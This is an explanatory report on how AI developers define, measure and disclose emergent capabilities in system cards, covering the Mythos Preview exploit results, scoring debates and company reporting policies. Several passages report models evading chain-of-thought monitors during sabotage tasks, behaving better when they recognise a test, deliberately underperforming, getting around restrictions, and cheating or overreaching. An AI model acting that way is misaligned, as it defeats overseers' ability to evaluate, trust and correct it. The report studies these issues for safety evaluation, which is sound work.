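# How AI developers report emergent capabilities in system cards

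## What an emergent capability is and what a system card contains

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day. It describes what the model can do, how the developer and outside groups tested it, what safeguards apply to it, and how the developer decided whether to release it. Developers also use system cards and accompanying technical posts to report capabilities they did not set out to produce. The usual word for these is "emergent", which has at least three meanings in this field.

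On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked the model to turn flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. The company's previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded at this task twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The researchers wrote that the company had not explicitly trained the model for this. Largely because of these skills, Anthropic kept the model from general release and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive work.

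### Three senses of "emergent"

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They measured size by the computation used in training and by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Scores on an emergent ability stay close to what random guessing would earn across a long run of small models, then climb well above that level beyond some size.

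On short arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They also cautioned that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data can let a smaller model acquire it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes a dispute over whether the jumps are as sudden as they look, because the choice of scoring method may produce them.

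Carlini and colleagues used the word differently. They made a training-origin statement, which is a developer's statement about whether it trained for a capability or got it as a side effect. Such a statement can be true even if every smaller model has the same capability.

People also call a capability emergent when the developer did not expect it. This label depends on the developer's forecast, so it can change even when the model stays the same.

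The three senses often overlap, which is probably why writers conflate them. Wei and colleagues did so in passing when they called some abilities unpredictable partly because the training data did not explicitly include the tasks. But an ability can be emergent in one sense and not in another, as some cases show.

Take instruction following. Researchers fine-tuned models, that is, trained them further, on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions, so that the models would respond properly to instructions they had not met before. They were training for exactly this ability. Yet the procedure made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, and it helped only at around 100 billion. The ability was emergent with scale and the researchers had trained for it on purpose. (Another group soon got the same behavior out of smaller models with a different architecture, so "absent in smaller models"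 held only for one family.)

Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell which meaning of a word a sentence calls for, show that an ability can be emergent with scale and still be expected. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the test at 175 billion parameters when the prompt held one worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM then scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters without that redesign, which went against the earlier diagnosis. Anyone who trained a model of PaLM's size afterwards had good reason to expect the ability, but it was still emergent with scale because smaller models lacked it. Conversely, a skill that small models had all along, but that nobody had tested for, would be unexpected when discovered without being emergent in Wei and colleagues'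 sense.

Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits was only partly unexpected, although Anthropic says it did not train the model for this. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, called the model a step up in a landscape where cyber performance was "already rapidly improving". Anthropic also saw early signs during training that the model's general capabilities would be very strong. This evidence made further improvement likely, but it did not show how large the improvement would be or that the model would produce 181 exploits.

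When a developer writes that a capability "emerged", the evidence readers need depends on what the developer means by the word. If it means that the capability appeared with scale, readers need results from a series of models of known size. If it describes how the capability arose in training, they need to know the training data and tasks, which outsiders rarely do. If it means that the capability was a surprise, they need a forecast written down beforehand.

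### Capability, propensity and the terms of testing

A capability is what a model can do when someone directs it and it tries, while a propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. Carlini and colleagues specified that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser "when directed by a user to do so". This describes a capability and doesn't establish whether the model would ever attack a system on its own.

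Capability and propensity can move in opposite directions. As one check on its models, OpenAI monitors their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra controlled its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without the monitors noticing when testers told it to. But in OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The propensity measurement is less reliable than the capability measurement because, as OpenAI acknowledges in the card, a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

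Measuring a capability requires elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. If elicitation is weak, a low score may reflect the testers' effort more than the model's limits. This matters most in a rule-out evaluation, a test designed so that failing it shows the model lacks a dangerous capability. Failure is reassuring only if the testers tried hard. If the model passes, the test can no longer rule out the capability, though the model may still lack it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) addresses part of the elicitation problem by plotting scores against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does on a problem, so readers can see whether more effort was still raising the score.

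A model's results also depend heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold to look for unknown flaws. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. They first had the model rank the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to hold an interesting bug, then ran many copies in parallel, each on a different file. A final copy checked whether the reported bugs were real and worth attention. The results therefore reflect both the model and the scaffold, but the team had used the same scaffold in earlier exercises, which makes comparison with older models fairer.

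A snapshot is a saved version of a model from one point in its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports results for the final snapshot unless otherwise noted, but the alignment part also describes the behavior of earlier snapshots, and some risk tests used a version without safeguards. A reader who misses this could think the released model did something that only an earlier version did. Snapshots also complicate comparisons across cards. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those in the older cards.

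Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or answers, which lets the model reproduce a solution it could not have worked out. OpenAI worried about contamination in ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into exploits, so it built a second version for GPT-6 Astra using flaws from the previous three months. Carlini and colleagues went further by using flaws that nobody had reported before. A newly found flaw rules out a memorized answer but doesn't show whether training included practice on similar problems, which a training-origin statement is supposed to disclose.

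Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is now saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for it to measure the differences between them. A capability can then keep improving without raising the score. Developers respond by writing harder tests and retiring old ones. For the Astra card, OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads) because recent models had saturated them. Replacing a test interrupts the record of results, because the new one has no earlier scores.

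### From model cards to system cards

The system card developed from the model card, a much shorter document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that developers provide a record of one to two pages with each trained model. Mitchell and colleagues were concerned about bias, because researchers had found commercial face recognition failing on darker-skinned women, and such errors had come to light only after the systems were in use. A model card was to report performance separately for groups of people, such as by age, sex or skin type, and for combinations of these.

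The proposed card had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards as examples, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Each model does one job, and its card reports how well it does that job and for whom. A heading for uses outside the intended scope contains warnings to the user. None of the nine sections is meant for abilities that the developers did not foresee, though a model as narrow as a smile detector had little need for such a section.

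*System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) traces the history from there. Meta introduced "system cards" in 2022 as a prototype, and an early example covered how Instagram ranks posts in its feed. Meta reasoned that a card for one model captures too little, because a product combines many models with design choices and policies. OpenAI used the name in 2023 for its document on GPT-4, which focused more on danger. More than fifty experts took part in adversarial testing. The nonprofit ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, and OpenAI reported that it probably could not, at least in the setting ARC tried. Unlike anything in a 2018 model card, this test looked for an ability that was not part of the product's purpose. OpenAI also conceded in the card that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations were incomplete.

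With the later GPT-4o card, OpenAI began to place results in risk categories that affected whether it could release the model. This tied the card to a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous capability that a company defines in advance in its safety policy and that triggers stronger safeguards. Samadi's main reservation about system cards is that companies control the documents that describe their own systems.

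By 2026, the two pages had grown to book length in Anthropic's case. The last section of the Mythos Preview card begins on page 245. OpenAI's cards are shorter, and the last section listed in the contents of the GPT-5.6 card begins on page 79. Cards also change after publication. Within four weeks of releasing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI had corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, reworked parts of the alignment section and added appendices on other models. It is therefore safest to cite a card's figures with the date of the version used.

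### Inside the Claude Mythos Preview card

Anthropic has since published a card for a newer model with two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Mythos Preview card is still the natural one to examine, because this report began with that model.

| Part of the card | First page | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduction | 10 | Training data in outline, release decision |
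| Risk evaluations | 16 | Chemical and biological weapons, autonomy |
| Cyber | 47 | Tests of finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Alignment assessment | 54 | Behavior in use and training, audits, study of the model's internals |
| Model welfare | 145 | Interviews, measures of apparent emotion, outside assessments |
| Capabilities | 184 | Scores on standard benchmarks |
| Impressions | 199 | Outputs and anecdotes from staff |
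| Appendix | 219 | Safeguards, bias, misuse of agents |

The risk evaluations follow Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and update its latest risk report, a periodic document that assesses the risk of all its models together. Most of the tests here are for dangers that the policy already lists. For example, experts probed the model for help with biological weapons, and a trial measured how much it helped people with a virology protocol. Such tests would miss a capability that isn't listed. An internal survey and a trajectory on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are broader. The research group Epoch AI devised the ECI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. An unusual rise in the index can show that something has changed, but not which skill caused the rise.

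The cyber section is only seven pages long, although the model's cyber capabilities largely determined how it was released. Anthropic gave these capabilities their own section because they were so strong, and notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict the release. Much of the detail is in Carlini and colleagues' post, so a reader of the card alone would miss a lot of the evidence.

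An unforeseen capability probably has the best chance of surfacing in the card's alignment assessment, which fills about ninety pages. Parts of the assessment draw on reports from staff who used the model in a pilot, automated monitoring of that use, and monitoring of behavior during training. Because this activity is open-ended, a skill can turn up without anyone having named it in advance. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff use the model widely, and that the most concerning behaviors appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Those behaviors mostly reflected the model's propensities, but an incident in which a model gets around a restriction can also reveal a skill that no test had covered. The assessment also includes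 targeted capability tests, such as whether the model can hide a secret password.

The welfare part deals with whether the model has interests that matter morally, so a new practical skill would probably appear there only by accident. The capabilities part opens with a discussion of contamination, then gives benchmark scores in software engineering, mathematics, web search and other fields. These scores can show that a known skill has improved by a surprising amount, but they don't measure skills that have no benchmark.

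Anthropic first included the "Impressions" part in this card, reasoning that formal tests miss much of a model's character. It contains outputs that staff found striking, revealing or amusing, along with observations of the model talking to itself and replying to a user who only types "hi". Such a collection can include anything, so it is a plausible place to report something unexpected. But the examples are weak evidence, because they show only that something happened at least once. Staff picked them for their interest, so they don't show how often it happens.

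### How OpenAI and Google arrange theirs

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers two models, Astra and Sol. It begins with a safety overview and short sections on training and internal use. The "preparedness assessment" follows, measuring the models against the thresholds in OpenAI's safety policy. It covers three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each category, OpenAI separates the tests that inform its decision on a threshold from "additional informational assessments". The next part covers safeguards. Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards as they appear, lists two further parts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), one on model safety and behavior and one on alignment and monitorability. The preparedness assessment comes earlier than it did in the September card for GPT-6 Astra, where it was tenth, on page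 71.

The biology pages contain exploratory tests that leave some room for surprise. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of one, EUREKA-Bench, in which the model has to develop new computational methods for problems such as predicting what an enzyme does. OpenAI runs it because scientific creativity might open dangerous lines of research "that are hard to anticipate". The test scores a method's accuracy and novelty separately. In another test, Bio-Probe, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics had not yet made public. Using unpublished results also guards against contamination. OpenAI had to choose the field in advance for both tests, but for EUREKA-Bench it did not have to choose the method. Even so, if Mowshowitz is right in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's cards lack much of what Anthropic's contain, they tend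 to leave less room for surprise than Anthropic's do.

Google's equivalent of a system card for Gemini 4 is the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It presents mitigations first, then test results by threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (from page 21), cybersecurity (from page 33), harmful manipulation (from page 40) and loss of control (from page 63). In each chapter on misuse, Google describes how the harm might come about, assesses the model against a "critical capability level" (its term for a capability threshold), and reports what independent testers found. The cyber and manipulation chapters each have a heading for elicitation, and the weapons chapter has one for deliberate underperformance by the model, which would defeat elicitation.

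Each of these chapters starts from a harm that Google has already described, so there are few ways for an unlisted capability to be detected. Outside testers might find it by chance, or it might show up in the broader assessments under loss of control, which cover how much of Google's own AI research the models now automate, and cases of cheating and overreach.

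## Whether sudden jumps are real or produced by the way performance is scored

Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether some abilities really emerge suddenly as models scale up, or only seem to because of how the tests are scored. This matters for system cards because a developer might be able to predict some jumps by scoring the same tests differently.

Wei and colleagues gathered results on eight tasks from five families of models, tested with few-shot prompts, which show a model a few worked examples before the real question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, but those trained with thirty to fifty times as many did much better. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully, small versions of the Gopher model stayed at chance, while the largest, with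 280 billion parameters, beat chance by more than 20%.

Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection, that when a test gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, a model can improve for a long time without its score changing. They checked six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that small models gave increasing probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because the jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

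### How steady progress turns into a jump

Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right independently with probability p, and a single mistake fails the whole task. The model then completes the task with probability p^L.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 50 steps | Task length completed half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% | 3 steps |
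| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 69 steps |

The slope of p^L is L × p^(L−1), which is small until p gets close to 1. On a 10-step task, raising the per-step success rate p by one percentage point raises the success rate for the whole task by about 1.3 points when p is 80%, and by about 9 points when p is 99%.

A cyberattack can have this structure. The attacker has to find a flaw, trigger it reliably, get past the system's defenses and take control, and each stage involves many steps. A research project can have it too, because a bug in the code or a misread result can spoil the conclusion. If a task takes 50 steps, a model that gets 90% of steps right succeeds about once in 200 attempts, while one that gets 99% right succeeds about three times in five. The success rate per step has risen by only nine percentage points, but someone who tests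 only the complete task sees the model go from almost never succeeding to succeeding more than half the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for length. A model with per-step accuracy p has a success rate of s on tasks of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, which gives the last column of the table. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a short test, but it increases the task length at which the model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693.

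### Scoring the same answers differently

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that scoring probably explains the published jumps. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the chance p of getting each token right grows smoothly with model size, the chance of getting an L-token answer exactly right is roughly p^L, which can look like a jump. Multiple-choice grading also hides progress, because it gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. The right option's probability can therefore rise for a long time before it exceeds the others and the score changes.

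"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined a list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench that Wei had annotated by hand. The listed abilities appeared under only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so this pattern is more telling than it would be if most tasks used only those two metrics.

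Schaeffer and colleagues next rescored answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under accuracy, the larger models seemed to acquire these skills suddenly. The researchers then scored the same answers by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct each one, and on this measure the models improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy, which the original tests had been too small to detect.

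They also created jumps on purpose in image models, where to their knowledge nobody had reported any:

- They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.
- They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with size. It jumped when the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a sequence right.
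- They got the same effect from an older type of network that reads handwritten digits, again by requiring several correct answers at once.

The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps seen in language models. The rescored arithmetic is more direct evidence, but it covers only the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered at the time, too few to show much about the shape of a curve. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, disputes that the jumps "evaporate" in the rescored plots and calls the criteria for counting a case as emergent debatable. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that their criticism applied to the emergent abilities reported so far, and that language models may still have emergent abilities.

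### What the choice of metric leaves unexplained

Some jumps remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 datasets. They compared the models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in its training text, rather than by size. On eight datasets, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

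Du and colleagues repeated the two exam tests with graded scores, and the threshold remained. One of these was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to show that the jumps of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under a different score. It adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. A model that guesses evenly, giving each of four options 25%, scores 0.75. The Brier score improved before the threshold but was still no better than 0.75, because the models were becoming less confident in wrong answers but could not yet identify the right ones. A smooth Brier curve can therefore hide a real threshold, though Du and colleagues did not show that this had happened with LaMDA.

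The figure of 2.2 doesn't transfer to other developers' models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how a developer splits it into tokens.

A smooth metric isn't necessarily predictable either. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined each step in scoring individual multiple-choice questions, using five model families. On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the right answer closely tracked training compute for about 90% of questions. Once the right answer was compared with the listed wrong ones, this held for only 40%. Using the Brier score, which is smooth, did not restore the close relationship. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 20% to 30% but raises that of one wrong option from 10% to 35%. The larger model gets the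 question wrong even though it gives the right answer a higher probability. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

Luck in training also causes jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters, among other things. On addition problems, the results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average. The clusters also appeared with a continuous score, which measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trained small open models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size, and found sudden gains during training. The gains came when a model learned which earlier parts of a text to attend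 to for the task, and the timing varied with the seed. A developer that trains one model of each size could easily mistake a lucky seed for an effect of scale.

Researchers still disagree about how much the choice of metric explains. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) credits Schaeffer and colleagues with showing that apparent emergence largely disappears under smooth metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and inside models during single training runs. The results from Du and colleagues and from the experiments with seeds better support the review's conclusion. But those experiments mostly used models far smaller than today's frontier models, so they don't settle how often real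 thresholds occur in frontier models.

### Long tasks do not follow the formula exactly

The p^L formula assumes that steps are equally hard and independent, which is rarely true. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total of the numbers. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

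Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own errors. When the researchers planted mistakes in earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, and in a related test GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

When one error makes later errors more likely, a model does worse on long tasks than its accuracy on early steps would suggest. A model that corrects its mistakes does better than p^L, the probability of getting all L steps right if each is independently right with probability p.

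In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to time, proposing that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, and the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organization METR, found a larger gap, with the 80% tasks one-sixth to one-quarter as long. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later concluded that the failure rate drops as an agent gets further into a task, so agents do better on long tasks than his earlier model predicted.

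*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish that an agent's failure rate drops as it works through a task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of half the tasks of each length, and a 10% chance for the other half. On average it completes 50% of the one-hour tasks and 41% of the two-hour tasks. If every task had the same 50% hourly failure rate, it would complete only 25% of the two-hour tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall, even though it stays constant within each task. Under further assumptions, repeated runs of the same task help distinguish a real drop from differences in difficulty, because those differences make runs of the same task more likely to have the same outcome.

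Zhao also ran four preregistered experiments on two open models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered the models' accuracy on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in the short and long versions. The formula explains why success on long tasks can rise steeply, but testers shouldn't use a model's score on single steps to calculate its chance of completing a 50-step attack. They need to test long tasks directly to measure how often the model succeeds.

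### Forecasting an ability before it appears

A jump can matter even when the scoring fully explains it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the metric people care about may be discontinuous in many practical and policy settings. For example, an attacker whose exploit fails at the last step does not get into the system. Harm mostly depends on whether the whole task succeeds, so replacing an all-or-nothing metric with a smoother one would hide the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The smoother metric is still useful because it may give a warning before that point.

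Snell and colleagues tried to predict sudden jumps from models that still scored at chance. When they fine-tuned a weak model on a task, it began to score above chance earlier in pre-training than it would have with prompting alone, and more fine-tuning data moved this point earlier still. They fitted a curve to how this point moved with the amount of data, then extrapolated back to the few examples that fit in a prompt to predict when a prompted model would begin to succeed.

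They fitted the curve using only models with 3 billion parameters, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On MMLU, the method worked for models trained with up to 4.3 times more compute. The limit was 3.9 times on math word problems, and only 2.3 and 1.9 times on two other language tests. They also predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion.

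These are short forecasts. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had predicted performance across a 1,000-fold increase in compute for tasks on which models already performed better than chance. They also warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents that must combine many skills, which is the case that matters most for cyberattacks.

It therefore helps to know whether a model's success rate is zero or just very small. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes sampling answers from a model until one or two pass, then estimating the success rate from the number of samples. This can reveal progress between models that all score zero on an ordinary test. It doesn't work well for multiple-choice questions, because a model can soon get the right answer by guessing.

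More recent work looks inside the model for signs that an ability is about to appear. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with identical settings and different seeds. He predicted when each would learn to continue a pattern from earlier in the text by watching for a simpler mechanism that attends to the previous token. The times at which the mechanism and the ability appeared had a rank correlation of 0.977, and the mechanism typically formed about 15% of the training run earlier. Howe then tried to make the method fail by using an artificial language in which the simpler mechanism was useful for other reasons. The method gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which he had blocked the later ability, while a stricter rule that combined several signals gave none. The method needs a known precursor, and nobody has published one for an ability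 as complex as writing an exploit.

Post-training makes forecasts even harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can bring out latent abilities, so models with similar pre-training compute can perform very differently. The study therefore estimates an upper boundary on what models with a given amount of compute achieve, instead of a single expected score. The boundary is probably more useful for a safety decision, since a developer wants to know how capable its next model could plausibly be.

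### What a card should print

A system card that reports a jump should first define success precisely. "Completed the attack" could mean that the model crashed a program or that it took full control of a machine, which can take many more steps.

Alongside the success rate, the card should report a graded measure from the same runs, such as the average number of stages completed. If the graded measure has risen steadily over several models, the jump in the success rate is probably the p^L effect, and longer tasks may show a similar jump later. If both measures jump together, something else has probably changed. The graded measure needs a chance baseline too, because of what Du and colleagues found with the Brier score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, adds that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump also persists when the prompt is changed and when tasks of similar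 difficulty are compared.

Readers also need the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each. A model with a 1% success rate fails 100 attempts in a row more than a third of the time, so "0 out of 100" doesn't rule out an ability that an attacker could use by trying repeatedly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly argues that many prompts have a small chance of producing a given behavior, and that the highest of these chances matter more as the number of prompts grows.

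Finally, developers should state how they combine attempts. Many tests use pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds. An agent that gets 80% of steps right completes a 10-step task 11% of the time, but with ten independent tries it succeeds at least once 68% of the time. A card that reports pass@10 for a new model and single-attempt results for an old one could show a large jump even if the two are equally capable. Pass@k is suitable for assessing misuse when an attacker can retry freely and recognize success. For work that has to be right every time, the relevant figure is the chance that all k tries succeed, often written pass^k.

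Readers can't work out pass@k from an average success rate. A model with a 50% chance on every task has a pass@10 of 99.9%, while one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has the same average but a pass@10 of only 50%. METR's data are closer to the second pattern. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A card should therefore give the number of successes for each task. With n attempts at a task and f failures, readers can then estimate pass@k for k up to n as 1 − C(f,k)/C(n,k), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a task with 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 78%.

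## How company policies and laws decide what a card must report

Developers decide most of what goes into a system card, including how they score a test and how many attempts they report. They have also committed in writing to report on certain dangers, and laws in Europe and the United States now cover some of the same dangers. Most of these commitments and laws start from a list of capabilities that the developer must assess and publish something about, even when the result is unremarkable. Other capabilities appear in the card only if a broader rule covers them or the developer chooses to mention them.

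### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on December 2. The policy is voluntary and has four thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- AI that can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind.
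- AI that people rely on heavily, with enough access and autonomy that it could carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe.
- AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, for now judged only on AI research.

None of the four is about cyberattacks.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all the models it has released, plus any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research go significantly beyond those of models in an earlier report. This includes at least every model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The report must give Anthropic's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, its evidence about each model, its safeguards, and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. The policy lists four dangers as a minimum. Anthropic can add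 others it finds, but the policy doesn't say when it must.

Several models can come out between two risk reports, so Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also sets a requirement for individual models. Under version 3.1, which was in force when the Mythos Preview card appeared, the requirement applied whenever Anthropic publicly deployed a model that it judged "significantly more capable" than any in the latest risk report. Anthropic then had to publish a discussion of how the new model's capabilities and propensities changed the report's analysis. It could put this discussion in the system card.

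This trigger depends less on a list of dangers than most company rules do, because a jump in general capability is enough to set it off. But Anthropic must then discuss the analysis in the risk report, which is organized around the listed dangers. Neither version defines "significantly", and Anthropic decides for itself whether a model meets that standard. A model with one startling new skill and otherwise ordinary abilities might not count as significantly more capable.

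Anthropic has since narrowed the trigger, in a May change that Anthropic (2026) describes as a refinement of its approach to updates on individual models. Under version 3.4, Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public, including in system cards. Suppose it releases model B, which is far more capable than anything in the last risk report, and analyzes B's risks in a system card, then releases model C, which is slightly better than B. Version 3.1 required a separate discussion of C because C was far ahead of the models in the risk report, but version 3.4 doesn't because C is only slightly ahead of B. A series of small steps can therefore add up to a large increase in capability without requiring a new discussion, although the next risk report should cover the increase within six months.

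The rule for internal models is narrower too. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. Under version 3.1, risks from all the policy's thresholds counted, but under version 3.4 only misalignment and automated research do, so an internal model's unexpected skill at designing pathogens would not trigger the rule. The 30 days also run from Anthropic's determination, not from the model's first use, so a powerful model can be in internal use for longer than that before outsiders read about it. Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, 42 days before the card appeared, though this doesn't show that Anthropic broke the rule.

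In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic applied the policy to a model it judged significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, assessing each of the four dangers in turn. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, though it was less confident about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. The 181 Firefox exploits played no part in these conclusions. This policy did not require Anthropic to restrict the model's release or to include the card's cyber section.

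When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it stopped using tests specified in advance to decide whether a model was near a threshold, and gave as one reason that such tests "may miss emerging risks". It has since had to make a case from all the evidence it has. This helps if a new test or an odd observation bears on a danger the policy already lists, but it doesn't add dangers to the list.

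Outside reviewers might notice a gap in a risk report. Anthropic must get an external review if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic has removed information that matters for judging the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the capability condition "a very high bar". Anthropic must also arrange a public or private review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that approves the choice of reviewers, asks for one. It can invite a review when none is required. The reviewers' brief includes whether the report has enough information to assess "the identified risks", which covers only risks someone has already identified, but reviewers may raise other concerns. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a private version of the August report, agreed that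 catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

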